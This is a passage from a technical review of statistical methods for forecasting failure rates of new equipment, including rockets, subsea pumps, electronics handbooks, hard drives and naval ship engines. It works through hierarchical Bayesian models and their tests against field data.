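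Cross and Vesely then assigned the 15 failures to seven kinds of part and divided each kind's failures by the number of those parts that had flown. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical two-stage rocket with three liquid engines and two solid motors on the first stage and two liquid engines on the upper stage. Avionics are the flight electronics and software, the fairing is the shell around the payload, and thrust vector control steers the rocket by changing the direction of its exhaust.

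| Part | Failures / number flown | Failure probability of one | Number on new rocket | Failure probability of all | With credit for proven parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 / 151 | 0.0132 | 1 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 0.0099 | 3 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| Solid motors | 1 / 161 | 0.0062 | 2 | 0.0124 | 0.0035 |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 / 148 | 0.0203 | 2 | 0.0401 | 0.0049 |
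| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 0.0136 | 1 | 0.0136 | 0.0136 |
| Fairing separation | 3 / 149 | 0.0201 | 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| Thrust vector control | 1 / 512 | 0.0020 | 7 | 0.0136 | 0.0087 |
| Whole rocket | | | | 0.134 | 0.090 |

The whole-rocket figure is not the sum of the column above it, which would be 0.142. Adding the probabilities counts a flight twice if two parts fail on it, although the mission can be lost only once. The rocket succeeds only if every part works, so if part $i$ has failure probability $p_i$ and the rocket carries $n_i$ of them,

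$$p = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i}$$

Multiplying the seven survival probabilities gives 0.866, so the probability that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.866 = 0.134. This is only slightly less than the sum of the seven failure probabilities because those probabilities are small. For ten parts that each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the sum would be 100 percent, while the correct answer is 65 percent.

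The formula treats failures as independent, which is doubtful for a new design. A design flaw in the first-stage engine would be in all three copies, so three engines are not necessarily three times as risky as one. The part rates are also rough, since a single failure in 161 solid motors is compatible with a true failure probability from about 0.02 to 3.4 percent.

The last column gives credit for parts that have already proved themselves. Cross and Vesely first estimated how the failure probability of the whole rocket would fall with each successful flight: 0.134 before the first, 0.070 after one, 0.024 after five and 0.013 after ten. They then made similar estimates for each kind of part. In their example, the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the thrust control units had flown on other rockets, so they received credit for five flights. The first-stage engines, the avionics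 and both separation systems were new and received none. The failure probability fell from 0.134 to 0.090. (The thrust control figure seems to credit three of the seven units, although the description implies four. Correcting this would lower the total by less than 0.002.)

Cross and Vesely want analysts to justify choosing five flights, rather than two or eight, with the part's flight history, extra tests and evidence that engineers fixed the causes of earlier failures, but no formula turns that evidence into a number of flights. The choice greatly affects the forecast. Removing the credit for the upper-stage engines alone would raise the rocket's failure probability from 0.090 to 0.122. At the extremes, a new rocket from an average programme would start at 0.134, and one whose programme had found and corrected every hidden defect would start at 0.013.

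How much each flight changes the estimated failure probability depends on the weight of the prior. The published whole-rocket figures match a beta prior equivalent to only about 1.1 flights, with which five successes lower the estimate to 0.024. With a prior equivalent to ten flights, the same five successes would lower it only to 0.089.

The credits can also be used to combine this estimate with a conventional risk assessment, which usually describes a mature vehicle and so leaves out most early design errors. If $p_0$ is the mature estimate, $p_\varepsilon$ the early-flight estimate and $f$ the fraction of early risk that remains, the combined probability is $(1-f)p_0 + f p_\varepsilon$. For an upper-stage engine with five flights of credit, $f$ is 0.12. If its mature failure probability were 0.002, the combined probability would be 0.88 × 0.002 + 0.12 × 0.0203, or about 0.004.

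For this rocket, the part-by-part calculation gives 0.09, close to the 0.10 from counting failed flights. It also shows that the upper-stage engines contribute the most risk before credit for experience is applied, and the new first-stage engines contribute the most afterward. The rocket is hypothetical, so no flight record can test the result. Credit for experience can also mislead when the technology is new. Rajchel gives examples from two manufacturers with long records: the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 Max and the missile-tube welds that Electric Boat made for the submarine *Columbia*.

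### Moving known equipment to new surroundings

Sometimes familiar equipment will be used in a new environment. Oil companies have long records for pumps on platforms but few for pumps on the seabed, where repairs are very expensive. Rahimi and Rausand (2013), in *Prediction of failure rates for new subsea systems*, start from the platform ("topside") failure rate and adjust it for the factors that differ underwater. Kumar (2016), in *Prediction of failure rates for subsea equipment*, explains their method step by step.

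Engineers list the failure modes of the pump, the causes of each mode and the factors that influence each cause, such as location, load and frequency of maintenance. Each influence gets a score from −3 (much less harmful on the seabed than topside) to +3 (much more harmful). The engineers average the scores for each cause, giving more weight to the more important influences, and divide by 3, so that the result $s_j$ for cause $j$ lies between −1 and 1. If $w_{ji}$ is the share of failure mode $i$ that cause $j$ accounts for on the seabed, the new rate is

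$$\lambda_i^{\text{subsea}} = \lambda_i^{\text{topside}}\left(1 + c_i \sum_j w_{ji}\, s_j\right)$$

The constant $c_i$ comes from limits that experts set in advance on how far the rate may move. In the pump example, which Kumar adapts from Rahimi and Rausand, the seabed rate may range from 0.3 to 1.1 times the topside rate. So $c_i$ is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 if the weighted score is positive and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it is negative.

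For example, the topside pump fails to start 40.7 times per million hours, always because of a mechanical fault. On the seabed it will get maintenance every five years instead of every year, which the engineers score as +1 (slightly worse). The weighted score is 1/3, so the new rate is 40.7 × (1 + 0.1/3) = 42.1. The same calculation for low output and unwanted stops raises the total from 224 to 228 failures per million hours.

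By this forecast, a pump that works on the seabed, gets a fifth of the maintenance and may carry up to twice the load would fail less than 2 percent more often. That result comes largely from the upper limit of 1.1, which rules out a rise of more than 10 percent whatever the scores. If the experts had allowed the rate to triple, the same scores would have given 305, a rise of 36 percent. The limits affect the forecast more than the scores do, and experts set them with little data from the seabed.

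The formula also can't produce a rate for a failure mode that exists only underwater, so the analyst has to get that rate from experts or technical reports and add it separately. *Assessment of failure rates and reliability of floating offshore wind turbines* addresses the same gap, since a floating turbine has supporting structures that a turbine on land lacks. Its model corrects the onshore rates for the parts that both turbines have and infers the rates for the other parts by analogy. The resulting rates are higher than the onshore ones.

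### Handbook predictions and their record

For electronics, engineers have often taken the class rates from a published handbook. The best known is MIL-HDBK-217, which the US military first issued in the 1960s and last revised in 1995. Its compilers fitted curves to field failure data to get a base rate for each type of component and a set of multipliers for its conditions of use. For one common type of transistor, the failure rate per million hours is

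$$\lambda_p = \lambda_b\, \pi_T\, \pi_R\, \pi_S\, \pi_Q\, \pi_E$$

where $\lambda_b$ is the base rate and the multipliers stand for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Suppose the base rate is 0.001 and the multipliers are 2, 1, 0.5, 2 and 5. The predicted rate is 0.01 failures per million hours. A circuit board with 500 such parts would have a rate of 5, or a mean time between failures of 200,000 hours. Telephone companies, carmakers and other industries adapted the approach, and its successors include Telcordia SR-332, PRISM, 217Plus and the French FIDES guide.

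*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), a severe critique published as a signed appendix to the US National Research Council's report on the reliability of defence systems, compared predicted and measured times between failures for 14 products, mostly aircraft electronics and computer equipment. The measured time ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the prediction. Twelve of the 14 products ran longer between failures than predicted, typically about four times as long. Peter and colleagues also write that office computers exceeded their predictions by three orders of magnitude, but their own figures show factors of 7.5 and 11.8.

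Forecasts for military equipment erred in the other direction. Jais and colleagues surveyed US defence systems in 2013 and found that predicted times between failures were 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated ones. In a 1987 test of an army radio, one vendor predicted 2,000 hours between failures and achieved 51, while another predicted 2,304 and achieved 6,903. The errors run both ways, so no single correction factor would fix them.

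Predictions can make equipment look less reliable than it is because handbooks lag behind the technology, so a new component gets the failure rate of an older, less reliable one. When engineers applied a model for 4-kilobit memory chips to 64-kilobit chips, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds. Predictions can also make equipment look too reliable by leaving out failures that don't come from components. Component faults caused only 22 percent of failures in one set of electronic systems and 16 percent in another, with the rest coming from design, manufacturing, software and other sources. A prediction that got every component right but left out everything else would overstate the time between failures by a factor of about 4.5 to 6. That accounts for much of the typical optimism in military forecasts, though not for a factor of 218.

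The handbooks also assume constant failure rates, so they can't represent early defects or wear-out. General Motors barred MIL-HDBK-217 in 1996, and a US Army regulation later barred it from requests for bids. But 80 percent of respondents to a 2008 Navy survey still used it.

Defenders have replied that critics hold the handbook to the wrong standard. Morris wrote in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability". On this view, the handbook is for comparing designs, and a simple method that everyone shares does that better than a more accurate one that each company applies differently. Naval engineers planning a new revision also argued that companies and governments worldwide knew the handbook and liked its simplicity.

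The available comparisons give this defence little support. Jais and colleagues found that the predictions could not reliably rank defence systems. For the nine radios in the 1987 test, the rank correlation between predicted and observed times is about 0.54, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. With only nine radios, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. So the predictions may have contained some information, but the radio with the longest predicted time was second best in the test, and the best radio had been predicted to rank fourth.

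The defenders have a better case against the claim that the whole family of methods can't be fixed. Peter and colleagues say that all the successors ignore the causes of failure, but in their own comparison they credit FIDES with identifying failure modes and mechanisms. Telcordia SR-332 and 217Plus let users combine handbook rates with field data. Peter and colleagues prefer to model the physical process behind each failure, an approach that their research centre has long promoted. They acknowledge that it is hard to combine many separate mechanisms into a failure rate for a complex system, and that the approach needs detailed knowledge of materials and loads. Engineers often don't have that knowledge early in a design.

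A handbook is probably most useful when the predecessor's own record corrects it. PTC's *Predecessor Analysis* describes this option for 217Plus and PRISM, which requires the old assembly's operating hours, its observed failures and its calculated reliability. The natural way to use these is as a ratio:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}}^{\text{observed}} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{new}}^{\text{handbook}}}{\lambda_{\text{old}}^{\text{handbook}}}$$

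If the handbook gives the old board 10 failures per million hours and the new one 12, and the old board actually had 4, the forecast for the new board is 4 × 12/10 = 4.8. Any error that multiplies both handbook rates by the same factor cancels out. The radio test does not refute this use, because it compared products from different vendors rather than successive designs from one vendor.

The ratio method can still give a wrong forecast, because it scales every failure by the change in the components. Suppose the old board had 10 failures per million hours, of which 2 came from components, and the handbook rate for the new board is twice as high. The ratio method forecasts 20 failures per million hours. If the design, manufacturing and software failures stay the same, the correct forecast is 12.

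## Estimating how much equipment types differ from one another

A part-by-part forecast gives one number and little idea of how far off it could be. The records of several earlier types can help, because they show how much failure rates vary from one design to the next. Statisticians estimate this variation with a hierarchical model, in which each type has its own failure rate and all the rates come from one shared distribution.

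### Units, types and the next type

A hierarchical model for engines has two levels. At the lower level, engines of the same type share a failure rate, so the number of failures $r_i$ of type $i$ in $T_i$ unit-years follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_i T_i$. At the upper level, the rates vary from type to type. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$:

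$$r_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i T_i), \qquad \ln\lambda_i \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\tau^2)$$

$\mu$ sets the typical rate and $\tau$ sets how much types differ. Logarithms suit failure rates because rates can't be negative and tend to differ by ratios. On the log scale, a type that fails twice as often as the typical one is as far from the centre as one that fails half as often.

The analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ from the earlier types and treats a new type as one more draw from the same distribution. A computer picks plausible values for $\mu$ and $\tau$, uses them to draw a failure rate for the new type, and then draws a number of failures at that rate. Repeating this thousands of times gives a prediction interval that accounts for both the differences between types and chance.

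Treating the new type as one more draw makes sense only if the types are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing data the analyst knows nothing that distinguishes the new type from the earlier ones. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, describe this as indifference, where someone guessing which of two products would be more reliable, before either had run, would have no preference. The analyst can still expect the types' failure rates to differ, without being able to say which will be higher.

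If the navy's new engine instead comes from a manufacturer that has never built an engine, a forecast based on the failure rates of established manufacturers' engines will have the wrong centre, and possibly the wrong spread.

### An example with five earlier types

Suppose the navy has long records for five earlier engine types, which failed 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60 times a year. The logarithms of these rates have a mean of −1.54, which corresponds to a typical rate of 0.21 failures a year, and a standard deviation of 0.67.

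The navy can calculate an interval for the typical rate or for the rate of a sixth type. Both use the factor 2.13, which comes from Student's t distribution and allows for having estimated the spread from only five values. The 90 percent intervals are

$$\text{typical rate: } \exp\left(-1.54 \pm 2.13 \times \frac{0.67}{\sqrt{5}}\right) = 0.11 \text{ to } 0.41$$

$$\text{sixth type: } \exp\left(-1.54 \pm 2.13 \times 0.67\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}}\right) = 0.045 \text{ to } 1.02$$

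The navy is buying a sixth type, so it needs the wider interval. With ten engines, it should expect between one failure every two years and ten failures a year, before allowing for chance variation in the number of failures. The narrower interval describes engines in general and is easily used by mistake for a single new type. Cross and Vesely warn about this mistake in their NASA estimate, where the range of 1 in 16 to 1 in 7 for the failure probability of new rockets applies to the average rocket and leaves out differences between development programmes.

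More data on the five old types would hardly narrow the interval for the sixth. The variance of the logarithm of a rate estimated from $r$ failures is about $1/r$, so even if each of the five rates came from only 20 failures, chance would account for about 0.05 of the observed variance of 0.45. Unlimited data on the same five types would probably still leave an interval of about 0.05 to 0.94.

More types would narrow it further. The table shows what happens if the typical rate and the spread stay the same.

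| Number of earlier types | 90% interval for the typical rate | 90% interval for the next type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11–0.41 | 0.045–1.02 |
| 10 | 0.15–0.32 | 0.059–0.78 |
| 20 | 0.17–0.28 | 0.065–0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0.21 | 0.071–0.64 |

With enough types, the interval for the typical rate shrinks to a point, but the interval for the next type never gets narrower than 0.071 to 0.64, because the types really differ. An analyst can narrow it further only by explaining some of those differences.

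Additional types help mainly by making the estimate of the spread, $\tau$, more precise. With five types, the 90 percent confidence interval for $\tau$ is about 0.44 to 1.59. If $\tau$ were 0.44, nine in ten types would have rates within a factor of 2 of the typical rate. If it were 1.59, the factor would be 14.

The interval also depends on the lognormal assumption. Without assuming a distribution, the navy can say only that the new rate has a 67 percent chance of lying between 0.10 and 0.60, the lowest and highest of the five known rates. This follows if the six types are exchangeable, because the sixth is then equally likely to hold any rank among them. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies this problem for groups that each have many observations. Its method with guaranteed coverage needs at least $2/\alpha - 1$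 groups for an interval with coverage $1-\alpha$, or 19 groups for 90 percent, however much data each group has. With five types, the increase in coverage from 67 to 90 percent comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

Dropping a type from the estimate is reasonable if engineers know of a cause of its high rate that can't recur, but a high rate alone is not a good reason. If the navy dropped the type with a rate of 0.60, the interval for the next type would be 0.058 to 0.47, which excludes a rate that one of its five types had.

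The spread also settles a question that the navy earlier had to answer by judgement: how much weight the prior should have. A gamma prior with the same mean and variance as the five rates has $a = 0.26^2/0.039 = 1.7$ and $b = 0.26/0.039 = 6.6$, so it is worth 1.7 failures in 6.6 unit-years. That is much less than the 4 failures in 20 unit-years that the navy assumed. If ten new engines ran for a year without a failure, the estimate would fall from 0.26 to 1.7/16.6 = 0.10. (The mean of the five rates, 0.26, is higher than the typical rate of 0.21 because the one bad type raises it. An owner budgeting for the expected number of failures needs the mean.)

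### Partial pooling

Hierarchical models also improve estimates for types that already have some data. An analyst could estimate each type's rate from its own record alone, which gives erratic results when failures are few, or lump all the types together, which hides the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each type's estimate towards the group average, more strongly where its own data are few. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is approximately

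$$\ln\hat\lambda_i = w_i\ln\frac{r_i}{T_i} + (1-w_i)\,\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1/r_i}$$

If the rate of 0.60 came from 3 failures in 5 unit-years, then with $\tau^2 = 0.45$ the weight $w_i$ is 0.57 and the estimate drops to 0.39. If it came from 60 failures in 100 unit-years, the weight is 0.96 and the estimate is 0.58. When equipment types differ widely, the $\tau$ estimated from the data is large, and each type's estimate stays closer to its own record.

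Pooling works best among units that fail in similar ways. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) pools records of paint failure from the same kind of compartment on different ships, because a single compartment rarely has enough defects to be estimated separately.

### Tests on equipment already in service

Lewis-Beck and colleagues applied Bayesian models to heat exchangers, disk drives and a product under warranty. In all three cases they forecast later failures among units that were already running. They did not test forecasts for an equipment type with no data.

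The basic hierarchical model gives each group its own Weibull shape parameter and its own early percentile, such as the age by which 5 percent of units have failed. Both parameters come from lognormal distributions that the groups share. The model uses the early percentile instead of the usual scale parameter, the age by which 63 percent have failed, because a record with few failures contains little information about the 63 percent age.

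Lewis-Beck and colleagues had data on 300 heat exchanger tubes from three nuclear plants, of which 11 had cracked. They estimated the Weibull shape under two priors instead of fixing it in advance. One allowed a typical shape from about 0.25 to 12.5. The other favoured shapes from 1 to 2.7, since cracking is a form of wear-out. The narrower prior produced higher crack forecasts, and the gap grew in later years. Under it, the lower end of the 95 percent prediction interval passed 30 tubes, a tenth of the total, in year ten. A heat exchanger can usually lose only 5 to 10 percent of its tubes before it needs replacing. They had no later inspections to check these forecasts against.

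The disk drives came from Backblaze, a cloud-storage company that publishes daily records of its drives. Some drives fail early from manufacturing defects, and all eventually wear out, so the model combines two Weibull distributions:

$$F(t) = 1-\bigl(1-\pi F_1(t)\bigr)\bigl(1-F_2(t)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the proportion of defective drives, $F_1$ describes early failures, and $F_2$ describes wear-out. All drive models share $F_1$, while $\pi$ and the wear-out parameters vary from model to model around common values.

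Lewis-Beck and colleagues fitted this model to data up to March 2016 and forecast the failures in each of the next 26 weeks. For two drive models they discuss in detail, the 95 percent intervals contained the observed numbers. For another, the forecasts were far too low for ten weeks, after which Backblaze removed most of the remaining drives. The test was easier than real planning because the researchers updated the list of drives in service every week, whereas an owner ordering spares six months ahead doesn't know which drives will still be in service.

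The warranty data covered 63,132 units of an unnamed product. Returns varied with the season, so Lewis-Beck and colleagues used four clusters of US states and Canadian provinces with similar seasonal patterns that Shan, Hong and Meeker had identified for the same product. They tried two models. In one, each unit accumulates damage, faster in some months than others, until the damage crosses a threshold. In the other, the risk on any day depends on the current month and the unit's age but not on past seasons. They used data from 2011 to 2016 to forecast returns in 2017 with both models.

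In the largest cluster, the 95 percent intervals contained the true number of returns 15 times out of 24 for the damage model and 19 times for the other model. If the intervals were accurate and the months independent, five or more misses would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Both models forecast too few returns in June and July, possibly because customers reported some failures late. These misses aren't evidence against partial pooling, because Lewis-Beck and colleagues had enough returns to fit each cluster separately and did so.

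A simulation study tested pooling on 300 artificial data sets for each combination of settings, with 5 or 10 groups in each set. Forecasts for a single group could be poor when failures were few, but they improved once each group had about 10 expected failures. A second simulation held one group at 6 expected failures and raised the number in the other four. The first group's upper prediction bounds became more accurate, although it had no more data of its own. This is good evidence that pooling helps when the groups come from one shared distribution, as the simulated groups did by construction.

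For a type with no data, $w_i$ is zero, so the forecast is the group average and any error in the assumed distribution directly affects it. The model can still produce a number, but data from three plants or five drive models would give very little information about how much a new one might differ.

### A test on drive models with no record

Backblaze's records have since grown long enough to test forecasts for drive models that had not yet entered service. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, used data on 504,624 drives of 99 models. These drives had 31,881 failures, including drives that Backblaze removed because they seemed likely to fail. Amer and Long fitted statistical models to the data up to the end of each year and forecast the next, for nine test periods from 2018 to mid-2026.

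In their basic model, all drive models share one curve of failure rate against age, and each drive model multiplies that curve by its own factor $Z$. The factors come from a gamma distribution with mean $\mu_g$, which depends on the manufacturer, the capacity, the year of introduction and whether the drive contains helium. If drive model $g$ has had $D_g$ failures, and the shared curve alone would have given $M_g$, the estimated factor is

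$$E[Z_g] = \frac{\alpha + D_g}{\alpha/\mu_g + M_g}$$

This is partial pooling again, with $\alpha$ acting as a number of imaginary failures. For a drive model with no record, $D_g$ and $M_g$ are both zero, so the estimate is $\mu_g$.

The estimated value of $\alpha$ is about 1.3, so in forecasting the failure level of a new drive model, a record of almost 32,000 failures on 99 models carries only as much weight as 1.3 failures of the new model itself. Without the information on manufacturer, capacity and so on, $\alpha$ would be only about 0.5. The weight is so small because drive models differ greatly. Among those with at least 500 drive-years, the largest factor is about 95 times the smallest.

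Over the nine periods, Amer and Long's basic model predicted 769 first-year failures among new drive models, but only 126 occurred. Two large Seagate models in 2020 account for most of the error, with 587 predicted failures and 43 observed. In the other eight periods, the model predicted 158 failures and 71 occurred, though in two of those periods it predicted too few.

The prediction intervals did better. Across several versions of the forecasting model, the 95 percent intervals contained the observed count for 94 to 96 percent of the 47 new drive models. This is weak support, because most of the new drive models ran too little in their first year to have many failures, and a wide interval will almost always contain a small count. An owner who ordered spares from the central forecast would still have bought about six times too many.

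Part of the problem may be that drive models aren't a random draw. Weighted by time in service, the factors for Backblaze's drives averaged 0.76 of what the drives' characteristics predicted. Amer and Long could not establish why, but trying several models and buying more of the good ones would explain it. An engine that a navy picks after competitive trials might also be better than a random draw from past types.

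Hierarchical models can also be overconfident about types with long records. With a fixed factor for each drive model, the 95 percent intervals contained only 44 percent of the annual failure counts for drive models with at least 20 earlier failures. Failure rates change from year to year. One- to two-year-old drives of one Seagate model failed at a rate of 6 per 100 drive-years in the spring of 2013 and 61 in the summer of 2014. When Amer and Long let failure rates vary by year, both for the whole fleet and for each drive model, the intervals contained 92 percent of the counts.

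Forecasts were less accurate when each drive model had its own wear-out shape. One version predicted 4.47 million failures for 2019, when 2,048 occurred. Almost all of the predicted failures came from a single Toshiba model, which had only eight failures on record and a fitted wear-out shape of about 12. Bayesian versions that drew the shapes from a shared distribution avoided such an extreme forecast, but their central forecasts were still 1.5 to 1.7 times the failures observed. Lewis-Beck and colleagues also let the shape vary between drive models, but they forecast only a week ahead, so the effect of errors in the shape had little time to grow.

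### When the new type is known to differ

If the analyst knows how the new type differs from earlier ones, a better model adjusts for that difference before treating the types as exchangeable. Statisticians studying naval engines have adjusted for production era, and Amer and Long adjust for the manufacturer and capacity of drives. Adjusting for these two characteristics reduced the unexplained variance between drive models by 60 percent and improved the central forecasts in eight of the nine test periods. It hardly changed the score for the whole predicted distribution, which was already wide enough to allow for the differences.

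*A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems* (Johnson, Moosman and Cotter, 2005) takes a similar approach to new rockets. The model uses a quality index to separate experienced from inexperienced manufacturers for the first few launches, then pools the two groups on the assumption that the newcomers have gained experience.

Sometimes analysts know that one set of conditions causes more failures than another, but not how many more. Armies test vehicles first during development and then under operational conditions, where a short trial may produce no failures. Liu (2026) built a prior for the operational failure rate from the failures in development trials and the knowledge that operational conditions are harsher. This prior gives a lower bound on the mean miles between failures even when the operational trial produces no failures. Treating the two phases as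 exchangeable would probably make the vehicle look too reliable.

American analysts have used hierarchical models for the same purpose. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, point out that a single test phase often gives little confidence in a reliability estimate because it is short and produces few failures. For the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a family of US military vehicles, Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues combined data from three phases. These studies share information between trials of the same vehicle or family, where the differences are probably smaller than between generations.

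### What a perfect record of earlier products is worth

For safety-critical equipment, the question is often whether a flawless record of earlier products justifies confidence in a new one. Littlewood and Wright studied this for software that must respond correctly to each demand, such as a signal to shut down a plant. In their model, each product has its own probability of failing on a demand, drawn from a beta distribution that describes the product family and has unknown parameters $a$ and $b$.

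In the example, three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without a failure. The table gives the probability that a fourth product will handle its next 10 million demands without a failure, given different evidence and different priors for the family.

| Prior for the family | No evidence | Fourth product's own 10 million perfect demands | Three earlier products' perfect records | Both |
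|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ from 0 to 1, $b$ from 1 to 2 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| $a$ from 0 to 1, $b$ from 1 to 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Average failure probability at most 1 in 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Average failure probability at most 1 in 100,000 | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.998 |

With the first three priors, the earlier products raise the probability greatly, but only to 0.75. The new product's own record is much more informative. Once that record exists, adding evidence from the earlier products cuts the chance of a failure in the first row from about 4 percent to 1 percent, which could still be valuable because that evidence costs almost nothing.

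Littlewood and Wright conjectured that after $k-1$ perfect products the probability for the next one approaches $(k-1)/k$. A short calculation shows why. For large $n$, the chance that a product survives $n$ demands is roughly $n^{-a}$, or $e^{-a\ln n}$. Each perfect record multiplies the prior by this factor, so with a flat prior on $a$ and three earlier products the answer is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-4a\ln n}\,da}{\int_0^\infty e^{-3a\ln n}\,da} = \frac{3}{4}$$

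The number of demands cancels out. If the earlier products had each survived a billion demands instead of 10 million, the probability of the fourth surviving 10 million would rise only to about 0.79. Three more products that each survived 10 million demands would raise it to about 0.86. As with the five engine types, records of additional products add more information than longer records of the old ones.

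The 0.75 depends on the flat prior. If the prior density were proportional to $a$, making near-perfect families less likely, the same calculation would give $(3/4)^2$, or 0.56. The last row of the table uses a prior that already favors a very reliable family, so the earlier products change the result very little.

Summarising such a forecast by its average can mislead. After the fourth product's own perfect record, its mean failure probability is 0.040 under the first row's prior and 0.0005 under the second's, but its chance of surviving another 10 million demands is slightly higher under the first. A small probability that the product has a very high failure rate can account for most of the mean while hardly affecting the chance of a perfect run.

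Littlewood and Wright did not examine earlier products that had failed, and they present their numbers as illustrations. Their model is still a useful check on a manufacturer that cites its past successes. To claim much more than 0.75 from three perfect products, the manufacturer has to justify a stronger prior with evidence other than those three records.

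## Production era as a predictor for naval engines and power transformers

Before any unit of a new type runs, a buyer knows when the type was designed and built. Types from the same era tend to share materials, factories, design rules and cost pressures, so their failures may be more similar than those of types picked at random. If so, adjusting for production era should improve a forecast.

### A three-layer model of ship engines

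A South Korean warship must carry its own spare parts because it cannot be resupplied during a mission. Moon and Choi (2020), in *Hierarchical spline for time series forecasting*, used repair records from 99 of the navy's combat ships to forecast engine failures. The ships had five types of propulsion engine, unevenly distributed: 6 ships had type 1, 27 had type 2, 43 had type 3, 19 had type 4 and 4 had type 5.

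Together the records cover about 31 years of engine life, but each ship supplies only a small part of that. A later case study of the same ships, Stan's *gaussian process*, reports 653 yearly observations, or between six and seven per ship (Stan is the modelling software that Moon and Choi used). Moon and Choi's failure rate is a scaled count of failures in each year of a ship's age. It does not account for running hours, so a ship that sailed more would look less reliable.

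Moon and Choi wanted a curve that could fall, level off and rise again with age. A single polynomial flexible enough to do this tends to follow the noise in the data. A spline instead divides the age range into intervals, uses a simple polynomial in each and joins the pieces smoothly. They used a B-spline, which builds the curve as a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions $B_k(t)$, each covering only a limited range of ages.

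The simplest bumps are triangles. Suppose they peak at ages 0, 10, 20 and 30, with weights of 0.2, −0.4, 0 and 1.0. At age 15 the curve is halfway between −0.4 and 0, at −0.2, and at age 25 it is 0.5. Doubling the last weight raises the curve at age 25 to 1.0 and leaves it unchanged at age 15.

For ship $s$ with engine type $e$, the scaled failure count $y_s(t)$ at age $t$ follows

$$y_s(t) \sim \text{Normal}\bigl(\mu_s(t),\,\sigma_y^2\bigr), \qquad \mu_s(t) = \alpha_s + \sum_k w_{k,s}\,B_k(t)$$

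$$\alpha_s \sim \text{Normal}(\alpha_e,\sigma_\alpha^2), \qquad w_{k,s} \sim \text{Normal}(w_{k,e},\sigma_w^2)$$

$$\alpha_e \sim \text{Normal}(\alpha_0,\tau_\alpha^2), \qquad w_{k,e} \sim \text{Normal}(w_{k,0},\tau_w^2)$$

The second line describes how ships vary around the curve for their engine type, and the third describes how engine types vary around a general curve for all engines. This is a hierarchical model with partial pooling, applied to whole curves instead of single rates.

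The forecast for a new ship is the curve for its engine type, given by $\alpha_e$ and $w_{k,e}$, or the general curve, given by $\alpha_0$ and $w_{k,0}$, if the type is unknown. The forecast for an unknown type should have a wider range, with an extra variance of $\tau_\alpha^2 + \tau_w^2\sum_k B_k(t)^2$ at age $t$.

Moon and Choi averaged the ships' records at each age, fitted a spline to the averages and used the result as a fixed general curve, rather than estimating the curve together with the rest of the model. This ignores the uncertainty in the curve, so the range for a new type is too narrow. Fixing the curve also gives every new type the same central forecast, a smoothed average of the 99 ships.

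### Forecasts for new ships and new types

Moon and Choi compared their model with ARIMA and Prophet. ARIMA is a standard method that extrapolates a series from its past values and forecast errors, and Prophet breaks a series into a trend and repeating cycles. They scored each method by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

For known engine types, Moon and Choi first tested the models on one extra ship per type. The hierarchical model had larger errors than both Prophet and ARIMA on types 3 and 5. They judged the sample too small, since the type 3 ship had only six observations, and switched to cross-validation, which repeats the test with different ships held out. The hierarchical model then had the smallest error on all five types, averaging 0.976 against 1.044 for Prophet and 1.096 for ARIMA. Cross-validation is a better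 test, but they switched to it only after an unfavourable result.

The test that matters most to a buyer used five engine types that were not in the training data.

| Unseen engine type | Hierarchical model | ARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.962 | 1.108 | 1.016 |
| 7 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 1.063 |
| 8 | 1.107 | 1.026 | 1.056 |
| 9 | 0.855 | 1.003 | 1.035 |
| 10 | 0.913 | 0.999 | 1.006 |
| Mean | 0.923 | 0.987 | 1.035 |

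The hierarchical model did best on four types and worst on type 8. Even if two methods were equally good, a given one would win on at least four of five types about 19 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence. Moon and Choi suggest that the type 8 forecast was poor because its data come from early life, when the records are incomplete. But the data for types 7 and 9 also come from early life, and the model's forecasts for those two types were its most accurate.

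The table doesn't test the value of the hierarchy either, because all three methods used the same averages across the 99 ships and differed only in how they drew a curve through them.

The size of the hierarchical model's advantage also depends on how well the competing models were set up. In a draft that Moon and Choi posted in September 2020, covering 98 ships, the hierarchical model performed best on all five unseen types, with a mean error of 1.063 against 1.175 for Prophet and 1.530 for ARIMA. ARIMA's error fell to 0.987 in the later version, perhaps partly because of a fix for cases where the automatic ARIMA procedure had returned zeros. This drop is more than eight times the final gap between ARIMA and the hierarchical model.

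The model's error was unexpectedly smaller for unseen engine types (0.923) than for known ones (0.976). The two figures come from different test ships, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that knowing the engine type helped.

### What an error near 1 means

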